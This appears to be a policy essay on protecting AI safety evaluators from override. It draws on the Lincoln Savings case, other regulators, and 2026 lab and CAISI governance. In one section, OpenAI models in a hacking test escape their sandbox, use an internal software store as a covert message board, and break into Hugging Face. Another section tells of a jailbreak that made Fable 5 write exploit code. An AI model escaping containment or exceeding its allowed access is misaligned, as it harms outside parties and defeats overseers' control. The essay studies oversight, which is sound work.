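# Protecting AI safety evaluators' judgments from commercial and political override

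## What it means to override a safety evaluator

A safety evaluator is a person or team that tests frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence systems, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and judges how dangerous they are. Evaluators work inside the companies that build these models (the "labs"), in government institutes and in outside organisations. Somebody else usually decides what happens to a model, and that person may want to launch a product or please a minister. Protecting evaluators' judgments means setting up an institution so that nobody can quietly change or suppress an unwelcome judgment, while someone remains accountable for the final decision.

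Bank supervisors have struggled with this problem for much longer than AI evaluators have, and one of their failures left an unusually full public record.

### Lincoln Savings and Loan, 1986–1989

Lincoln was a California savings and loan association, or thrift, a type of lender that took federally insured deposits and mostly financed house purchases. American Continental Corporation, a property company that Charles Keating ran from Phoenix, bought it in February 1984 for $51 million. Lincoln then cut back on home mortgages and moved into raw land, company shares and high-yield bonds. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, the three-member body in Washington that regulated thrifts, feared that such investments endangered insured deposits across the industry. In January 1985 it capped these investments at a tenth of a thrift's assets or twice its net worth, whichever was greater. This account comes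 from Sporkin, the federal judge who later heard the company's lawsuit, *Lincoln Savings & Loan Ass'n v. Wall*.

The Board's regional bank in San Francisco supervised Lincoln day to day. In an examination dated 12 March 1986, its staff and California's regulators found missing records, speculative trading and $1.2 billion of direct investments, about $600 million over the limit. L. William Seidman chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which ran Lincoln after the government took it over. He later asked his own examiners how they would have reacted to those findings at a bank they supervised. Seidman (1989) told Congress in *Lincoln Savings and Loan Association of California* that they would have sought an immediate cease-and-desist order.

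On 9 April 1987 five senators met the San Francisco examiners. A chronology in the Los Angeles Times (1991) lists them as Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, John Glenn, John McCain and Donald Riegle, all recipients of large political contributions from Keating. Four of them had met the Board's chairman, Edwin Gray, a week earlier. After the Senate Ethics Committee's ruling, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the senators learned at these meetings that Lincoln was under criminal investigation, and that Cranston and DeConcini still kept helping Keating until the seizure two years later.

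By 1 May 1987 the San Francisco staff had concluded that the government needed to seize Lincoln or gain control of it some other way. Gray took no action. He said the recommendation reached his desk about a week before he left office on 30 June, too late to complete the procedure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel to Probe Wall's Role in Lincoln S&L* (1989). His successor, M. Danny Wall, took over in July. That summer Cranston telephoned Wall to urge a prompt decision, and in early September Wall agreed to postpone a field visit to Lincoln and consider the matter at headquarters. Senator Warren Rudman described this sequence in a Senate speech reprinted in the Los Angeles Times' *Excerpts* (1991). In May 1988 the Board removed Lincoln from San Francisco's supervision and ordered a new examination by a different team.

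The new examiners reported on 11 July 1988. They classified $800 million of Lincoln's assets as substandard or worse, compared with $47 million in 1986, and recommended a special capital requirement. On 14 April 1989, the day after American Continental filed for bankruptcy, the Board appointed a conservator to run Lincoln. The FDIC found Lincoln insolvent by about $800 million, and Seidman testified that October that the agency expected an eventual loss of $1.5–2.0 billion. The Resolution Trust Corporation, which disposed of failed thrifts, put the cost at $2.6 billion in 1991 and later at $3.4 billion. That made Lincoln the costliest thrift failure ever, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Forecast Is Now $3.4 Billion to Liquidate Lincoln Savings* (1993). Thousands of small investors lost about $285 million more, though they stood to recover much of it through lawsuits.

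Wall defended rejecting the recommendation by telling the House Banking Committee that the Board "did not have a solid case in the fall of 1987". He conceded some mistakes but denied that Keating or the senators had swayed him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Trust Keating' Policy Assailed by House Panel* (1989). The Board had also found that San Francisco regulators leaked damaging information about Lincoln, and it suspected the regional staff of worsening a bad relationship with Keating. Two of the San Francisco regulators saw no reason for the rejection and told the committee that their superiors had "shot [them] in the back", in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *Warnings on Lincoln Savings Ignored, 2 Regulators Testify*.

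The 1990 court ruling favours the examiners, although it concerned the 1989 seizure of Lincoln and not the 1987 recommendation. Sporkin held that the Board was fully justified in seizing Lincoln, and that Lincoln's tax payments to its parent were sufficient grounds on their own. Between 1984 and 1987, Lincoln paid its parent about $94 million as its share of taxes, although it owed essentially none, under an agreement the two companies signed in March 1986. Strong grounds for seizure therefore probably existed in 1987, whether or not anyone in Washington had recognised them. Wall said that the Board looked favourably on Lincoln until California's thrift commissioner pointed out the payments.

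Nobody has shown how much the senators influenced the Board. The Ethics Committee's reprimand of Cranston did not settle this, because it was for linking fund-raising with official acts, and Rudman told the Senate that the effect on the Board was irrelevant to that charge. The $3.4 billion also doesn't measure the cost of the delay, because Lincoln had made most of its bad property investments between 1984 and 1987. The bond sales are a clearer example of that cost. An examiner whom California had picked to check the federal work wrote in the Boston Review that the Board let Lincoln's parent sell worthless bonds to elderly Californians for six months after regulators had warned that it was insolvent.

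### Finding, decision and override

The San Francisco examiners could conclude that Lincoln was unsafe, but they could not seize it, because Congress had given the Board "exclusive power and jurisdiction" to appoint a conservator. A *finding* is the evaluator's own written judgment, as distinct from the decision someone makes in response to it. For AI models, the most important decision is the *release decision*, which is the choice to deploy a model, inside or outside the lab, or to continue, delay or stop its development.

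An *override* is a decision by someone with authority that goes against an evaluator's finding. Wall's refusal to act in 1987 was an override, whether or not he was right. Suppose evaluators find that a model gives a novice real help towards making a pathogen. An executive might accept the finding in full and still release the model, arguing that new safeguards block the dangerous answers or that the same help is already freely available. The argument may be good or bad, but others can still compare the decision with the finding, which they couldn't do if the executive had the finding rewritten.

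*Escalation* means moving a disputed matter to a higher level. It can protect a finding by putting it before someone with more authority and less stake in the outcome, but it can also take the matter away from the evaluator, as the transfer to Washington did. The effect depends largely on whether the original finding is kept when the matter moves. In Lincoln's case, the Board threw out San Francisco's long examination and started another.

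*Capture* occurs when an overseer gradually comes to favour the interests of those it oversees or of its political superiors. It can happen without an explicit order. Darrel Dochow, whom Wall had put in charge of the Lincoln investigation, testified that he had "a feeling" that the three Board members wanted the matter settled "on a friendly basis". Staff who have that feeling may begin to choose their words to suit what they think their superiors want.

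Evaluators have *formal independence* when a law, charter or contract protects them, for example through a fixed term or a separate budget. Their *working independence* is how freely they reach and report unwelcome findings in practice. Evaluators can have one without the other. The Bank Board was legally an independent agency, but that status did not protect the San Francisco staff, whom the Board could remove from a case at will. The staff still showed considerable working independence, settling on seizure within about three weeks of facing five senators in a meeting.

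### How a judgment gets lost

The loss of an evaluator's judgment is easiest to see when the override is open, because the finding can be compared with the decision that contradicts it. Most other losses leave less evidence.

Softening happens while the finding is still a draft. A manager asks for a milder adjective or moves a worrying result to an appendix, and by the time the document is final there is nothing left to overrule. Outsiders are unlikely to notice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that what AI companies publish rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

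Evaluators can also run short of time or access. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the British government's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), calls rigorous testing on tight pre-release timelines a key challenge. Because of this, the institute sorted its tests into tiers. Automated checks took one to two weeks, including the report, and gave low confidence that testers had seen the most a model could do. Attacks by experts and studies with human volunteers could take several weeks. A lab that allows ten days has therefore chosen the shallow tests, whatever its motives, and the evaluators may then honestly report that they found little.

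Sometimes a finding is left unchanged but nobody acts on it. Seidman's staff judged that the July 1988 report on Lincoln called for immediate supervisory action, but Lincoln was not seized until nine months later. The same can happen at a lab that hasn't decided in advance what a bad result will trigger, because the response to each result then has to be negotiated. When the AI Security Institute described its early lessons, it was still working out such triggers and hoped eventually to define in advance which results would cross each threshold.

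The loss of a safety judgment is hardest to detect when no evaluator was asked to make one. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that draws on non-public information. A company can leave an awkward subject out of the contract. It can also commission tests only before a public launch, when its own staff may already have been using the model for months. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can do harm without ever being released to the public. The Lincoln papers describe a similar way of avoiding a judgment. A Bank Board attorney wrote in November 1987 that a colleague had instructions to dispose of a pending Lincoln matter because Wall wanted nothing about Lincoln to reach the Board, which would keep its members from voting on the matter.

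### Who evaluates frontier models, and what they can stop

The labs' own evaluation teams see a model first and usually see the most of it. They also work for the company whose product they are judging. Executives, or in some cases a board, decide whether to release the model. An internal team can block a release only if the company's rules give it that power, and the company can change those rules.

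Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, have mostly tested models by agreement with the labs. CAISI took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026 and has had its own political troubles. These institutes can only advise unless a statute gives them, or the department above them, the power to stop a release. The British staff thought the science "too nascent" for independent tests to certify a system as safe, and saw their role as checking companies' claims, helping developers improve safeguards and keeping government informed.

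Outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which specialise in testing frontier models, have no public authority and cannot stop a lab from releasing a model. Labs give them access under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. Some of their staff now work inside a lab as *embedded evaluators*, with access close to an employee's. The organisations' leverage comes from what they are allowed to publish and from the lab's wish to be able to name them as evaluators.

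### How three older regulators reach a decision

Bank examiners, drug reviewers and nuclear inspectors also report unwelcome findings, and have done so for decades.

In a US bank examination, examiners read loan files, test the bank's records and classify its weak assets as substandard, doubtful or loss. They write a report and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS), and also give it a composite rating. Supervisors then choose a response, such as an informal memorandum of understanding, a cease-and-desist order or, if the bank is failing, seizure. The bank can contest the result. In one case, which the FDIC published without naming the bank, federal and state examiners began work in September 2009 and gave a composite rating of 3, and the bank requested a review the following February. Another bank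 appealed its ratings to the ombudsman at its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (*Appeal of Composite and Component Ratings*, 2017). Both procedures are for banks that think their examiners are too harsh, so an examiner whose superiors are too lenient needs a different way to object.

No company may sell a new drug in the US until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the company must supply the proof that the drug is safe and effective, chiefly from controlled trials in patients. Agency physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists each write a review of their part of the application, and the statisticians often rerun the company's analyses from the underlying data. In difficult cases the agency asks a committee of outside experts for a nonbinding vote. A senior official then signs either an approval or a letter listing the application's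 deficiencies. That official may disagree with the reviewers, but their reviews stay in the file, and the agency publishes much of the file if the drug is approved.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at US nuclear power plants, where they can walk into the control room. Under a process adopted in 2000, an inspector who finds a failing first asks whether it is more than minor. If it is, agency staff estimate how far it raised the risk of an accident and give it a colour: green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of seriousness. Before any colour worse than green becomes final, an internal panel reviews the case and the plant's owner can contest the colour. The Commission publishes a table that links combinations of colours to its responses, from routine inspection through extra inspections to a shutdown, so a manager who wants to do less than the table prescribes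 has to depart from it visibly.

### Where the comparison breaks down

These agencies have the legal power to demand records, impose penalties and, as a last resort, close a bank, keep a drug off the market or shut down a reactor. Most AI evaluators depend on an invitation, and a lab that dislikes an outside tester's conclusions can decline to renew the contract. Lincoln's managers could not dismiss their supervisors. They complained and lobbied, and officials in Washington then took the thrift away from the San Francisco staff, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gonzalez Rips Regulators Over Lincoln S&L* reported. But Lincoln still answered to the Board, which could seize it and eventually did. Rules that assume a legal right of entry will not work for AI unless a law or a very firm contract provides that right.

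The older agencies also have mature tests. Drug reviewers broadly agree on what a sound trial looks like, and a bank examiner's view of a loan can eventually be checked against whether the borrower repaid. AI evaluators are less sure of their methods. The AI Security Institute listed ways in which users might get more out of a model than its testers had, such as further training or added software tools, and admitted that its own methods still needed much improvement. It also warned that testers can overstate what a model can do if they tune their methods on the same tasks they later score. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Models also change so often that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

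Weak tests strengthen the case for letting someone overrule an evaluator, who may well be mistaken, but not the case for editing the evaluator's finding, because an uncertain judgment is more useful with its doubts left in. Legal powers help only if the people who hold them are willing to use them. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board had the authority to seize Lincoln Savings and Loan throughout, but waited nearly two years to do so after its own examiners first asked.

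## Deciding who can overrule evaluators inside a lab

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published rules about who inside the company decides what happens after an evaluator reports a danger. OpenAI's are the most detailed, and outsiders have learned something about how they work in practice from a restructuring, a court case and a break-in by its own models.

### A finding's path through OpenAI

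Suppose OpenAI's testers find that a new model can attack reasonably well-defended computer systems from start to finish without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for severe risks, classifies such a model as "High" in cybersecurity and allows deployment only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the danger. The next level, "Critical", includes models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems on their own. OpenAI committed to halting development of models at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

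The Safety Advisory Group, not the testers, decides whether the model has reached High. The group consists of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company, and it receives the test results in a Capabilities Report. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper tests, such as attacks by human experts. It considers "the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were, so it can disagree with the testers. If members can't settle a question, the chair decides.

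Once a model counts as High, the group also reads a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI expects it to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

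The group only advises. "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can reject the group's recommendation and accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster", in the framework's word. Leadership also appoints the chair and the members. Members serve one-year terms, so anyone who resists a launch depends on leadership for another term.

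OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the group, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The framework does not require a leader who rejects a recommendation to record why. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it can do so without mentioning that anyone disagreed.

The status of OpenAI's testers is in dispute. In December 2025 OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical work (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows*, 2025). In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team remained (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

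Leaders can also accept a finding but narrowly interpret the rule it triggers. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity. For that rating, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm on its own initiative, before large-scale internal use. OpenAI kept the rating but treated this requirement, one of the rating's main consequences, as not applying. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, points out that no independent body could settle the matter before release.

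### The Safety and Security Committee

The board sits above the chief executive. The 2025 framework gives the board's Safety and Security Committee "visibility" into the process and the right to demand reports, and allows the board to reverse a decision. OpenAI's restructuring that October gave the committee stronger powers. The company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm with a stated public purpose, controlled by a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign report by staff of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, reviews each concession.

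Under those agreements, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but may observe the company's board meetings. The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release, and it is supposed to have a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract or explained which decisions it covers. In principle, the committee can still stop a release that the chief executive approves over the Safety Advisory Group's objection, provided it learns of the disagreement.

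The committee has used some of this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," he said, adding that requests for more information had delayed other models. He said the committee had met no pushback.

This is the best public evidence that anyone at OpenAI can slow a launch against the company's immediate interest, but it comes from the committee's own chair. Nobody has published the names of the models, the length of the delays or the reasons for them, so it isn't known whether the committee was backing a worried evaluator, overruling the Safety Advisory Group or reacting to something else. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked it to give up much.

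Not For Private Gain welcomes the two delays but doubts that the committee can do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that it has dedicated staff. All of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also serve on the company's board. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to add a second director who serves only the nonprofit. By early September it had not named one, and the two directors who joined in July sit on both boards and run companies that are OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

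The lack of staff is probably the most damaging of these objections. Directors who meet occasionally cannot rerun a test or read thousands of pages of logs, so they mostly know what management chooses to send them. They may have help that outsiders can't see, because the agreements oblige the company to supply the nonprofit with personnel at no charge, under a contract that is also secret. OpenAI's public description of the committee is short. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote that the committee provides "independent Board-level oversight", which doesn't answer the questions about staff and overlapping boards.

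### Who could have stopped the Hugging Face evaluation

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI had an early chance to stop the test. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a scan of its research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that the models were using an internal software store, Artifactory, as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call response staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". OpenAI's account of that day gives no reason for the advice.

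The models' activity knocked out the software store on 4 July. Staff took it offline, repaired it and restarted the cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The models had got into Hugging Face's production systems by 11 July, but OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July. Another internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. However, the leaders who handled the July outage did not realize the message board existed or understand why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

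As far as is known, no executive overrode a safety finding here. The warnings never became a finding that reached anyone senior. OpenAI's decision chain mainly covers deployments, and a prototype still in testing had no launch date to trigger a report. The framework does have a fast track for sending urgent risks to the Safety Advisory Group, but there is no public sign that anyone used it before the break-in.

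The committee's role is mostly unknown. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. A long analysis by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, did not resolve this. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7–13 July, so the analysis did not cover the judgment of 27 June.

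OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" and promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. In June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff need a reason to continue, so a junior engineer who is unsure no longer has to argue for a pause.

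Leadership also showed that it could stop expensive work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused two weeks of training for models it meant to deploy and put its largest planned run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity, the first to reach that level. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had still not updated the framework to specify safeguards for Critical models and was improvising them. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This would give evaluators a formal say in training decisions, when a model may already be dangerous but nobody is ready to launch it.

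### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model was safe enough to train further or deploy. They had to send their decision and the reports behind it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent.

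The policy had no tie-break for a disagreement between the two. Both had to approve, so a refusal by either should have blocked the decision, which gave the officer something close to a veto. The board and the trust received the decision but did not have to approve it. In 2025 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist. A co-founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but also has a large stake in the company's success.

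Gallagher reports that Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause development when it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Whoever signs off on a model has weaker grounds for refusing if a bad result no longer obliges the company to stop.

Google DeepMind relied on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company could deploy a model that had reached a dangerous capability level only after an "appropriate corporate governance function" had judged the safety case adequate. The framework listed several internal councils that might review the plans, including the AGI Safety Council. It did not name an individual decision-maker or specify what would happen if a council and the product side disagreed, so outsiders cannot tell whether a council's refusal would be final.

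Managers can also release a model on an old evaluation if they decide that it isn't really new. In February 2026 Google shipped an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson told Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on it. If so, the public had access to a new frontier model for a week while Google cited its evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro.

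### What the law requires of internal governance

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer reviews risk assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company, and which internal governance practices ensure that staff carry out the framework. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not specify who should make decisions under the framework, so a company could leave every decision to its chief executive and still comply.

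The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to assigning people responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking severe risks, and to giving them enough staff, money, information and computing power. They also commit to giving staff who assess risks enough independence to do so without bias. In principle, these commitments address several of the complaints about OpenAI's committee, but they don't give anyone a veto.

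Companies can also keep their best rules out of the document that the law enforces. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the California and EU requirements. Not For Private Gain objects that this document omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards, which appears in the Preparedness Framework. An executive who bypassed the group might break OpenAI's internal rules without breaking the ones that carry a fine. OpenAI says in the new framework that the two documents together describe its practices, and that the Preparedness Framework covers where it goes beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate, thinner document for legal compliance, according to Gallagher.

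### Evidence from bank risk officers

Banks also employ people to tell profitable colleagues to stop, and researchers can compare how those banks fared. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) studied about seventy of the largest listed US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) between 1995 and 2010. They used company filings to build an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. The index combined whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best-paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

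Companies that scored higher before the 2007–2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, a lower risk of extreme losses, and better profits and share returns. Over the whole period, companies with a higher score in one year tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses and a higher return on assets the next year.

It is hard to tell what caused what. A cautious bank may both lend carefully and pay its risk officer well, in which case promoting the risk officer at a reckless bank would achieve little. Alternatively, banks that plan to take big risks may hire stronger risk officers to manage them, in which case the true benefit would be larger than it looks. Ellul and Yerramilli used the previous year's index and compared each bank with itself over time, which helps rule out fixed differences between banks. But the results could still reflect a new chief executive who cuts risky lending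 and promotes the risk officer in the same year.

Who a risk officer reports to may also matter. In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had higher share returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. Again, the reporting line may not be the cause, because a board that wants to hear from its risk officer may already be more careful.

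Bank losses fall heavily on shareholders, so they have some reason to want a strong risk officer. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people who own no shares in the lab, so a lab's investors may have less reason to pay for one. The bank studies still provide the best numbers available, and they moderately support having a senior, well-paid risk officer who reports to directors. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has senior members, but it reports to the leadership that appoints them.

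### Advice, a veto, or a veto that the board can lift

The case for keeping evaluators as advisers is that their tests are still unreliable and somebody has to weigh a possible danger against the harm of delay. If evaluators only advise, one identifiable person can make that decision and answer for the result. Evaluators may also report more honestly when their findings are advisory. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that its binding commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. But an evaluator whose finding would automatically stop a launch can expect far more people to dispute it. Advice fails when leaders can ignore it with little consequence, or when they don't ask for it.

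A veto lets a safety officer block a release however badly the chief executive wants it, so the executive must persuade the officer or fix the problem. But a mistaken veto could hold up a useful model, or an update that repairs a security flaw, and no one could overrule it. The pressure Karnofsky describes would also fall on one person. If the chief executive can dismiss that person, the veto may last only until it is used against an important product.

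A compromise is to let the officer's refusal stand unless the board votes to lift it. None of the three labs is known to use this arrangement. At OpenAI the committee can halt a release, but if it does nothing, a model that the chief executive has approved goes out. Under the compromise, the model would wait until directors had heard the objection and voted to lift the veto. The chief executive would have to bring the dispute to the board, which could still correct an officer's mistake.

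A safety officer's veto would fail as a safeguard if directors lifted it whenever management asked. The board above Lincoln Savings' examiners had full power to act but didn't want to. A lab's directors would need sole power to appoint and dismiss the safety officer, and staff who can read the evaluators' original report. The chief executive should not vote on lifting the veto. OpenAI's two boards overlap almost entirely, which would be a serious weakness because most of the people hearing the appeal would also be responsible for the company's revenue.

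For models that may cause severe harm, a veto that only such a board can lift seems the best of the three, although no lab has tested it. Advice is probably enough for routine updates. Neither would have helped on 27 June, because no board can meet quickly enough to stop a test that goes wrong overnight. In such cases, any on-call responder should be able to stop the run alone, and restarting it should require approval from someone senior who doesn't need the test results.

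## Protecting government evaluators from political interference

Government evaluators have no product to sell, but they work for politicians who may want a model launched, delayed or withdrawn. In 2026 the US testing centre, CAISI, lost two directors. It also lost some of its freedom to publish and some of its independence from the White House. In June the administration forced two of Anthropic's models offline, apparently paying little attention to CAISI's findings.

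### CAISI's year

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement laboratory. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official description under its current name, lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but cites no statute. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that a $10 million government loan spread over two years brought this year's total to about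 $15 million.

In April the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but replaced him within days. A department spokesman confirmed that the job had gone to Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The department gave no reason for dropping Burns. The usual explanation is a Washington Post report, cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, that the White House had him removed on realising he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Accounts also differ on whether Burns had started work. Mitchell reports that he was still completing the hiring process, while Transformer reports that he was four days into the job.

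Transformer reported that in May the department took down, without explanation, a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. He asked them to let the centre publish its results as far as possible.

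The centre continued to publish some work. NIST lists an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in mid-June, and later work on other Chinese models and draft guidance on testing. The entries since June include no assessment of an American model. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, made the narrower complaint that the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. No order to stop has become public, so the claim that the White House imposed one rests on press reports, although the gaps in the list are consistent with it.

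Fall resigned on 20 July after three months, the department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). An official added that the appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns, but the department has confirmed only that Fall resigned. The letter requests a response by 1 September on the reasons for both departures, the deleted web page and the blocked reports.

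The accounts of a reporting line to the White House all come from unnamed people. In October The Information reported that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters repeated the story in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment. A White House official had told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce made the move necessary. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier. In November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's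 officials to report to it informally. The centre still had no permanent director. None of these accounts describes anyone in the White House altering a finding.

### The June directive against Anthropic

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

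The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios also reported that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times in advance and heard no objection. A letter from Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using the models without a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

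The public evidence about the jailbreak mostly supports Anthropic. In the company's own tests, every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. The administration had broader grievances. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had not taken the problem seriously, which a source close to the company denied. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out, after a dispute over who could use Mythos. These may have been good reasons, but outsiders know of them only through leaks.

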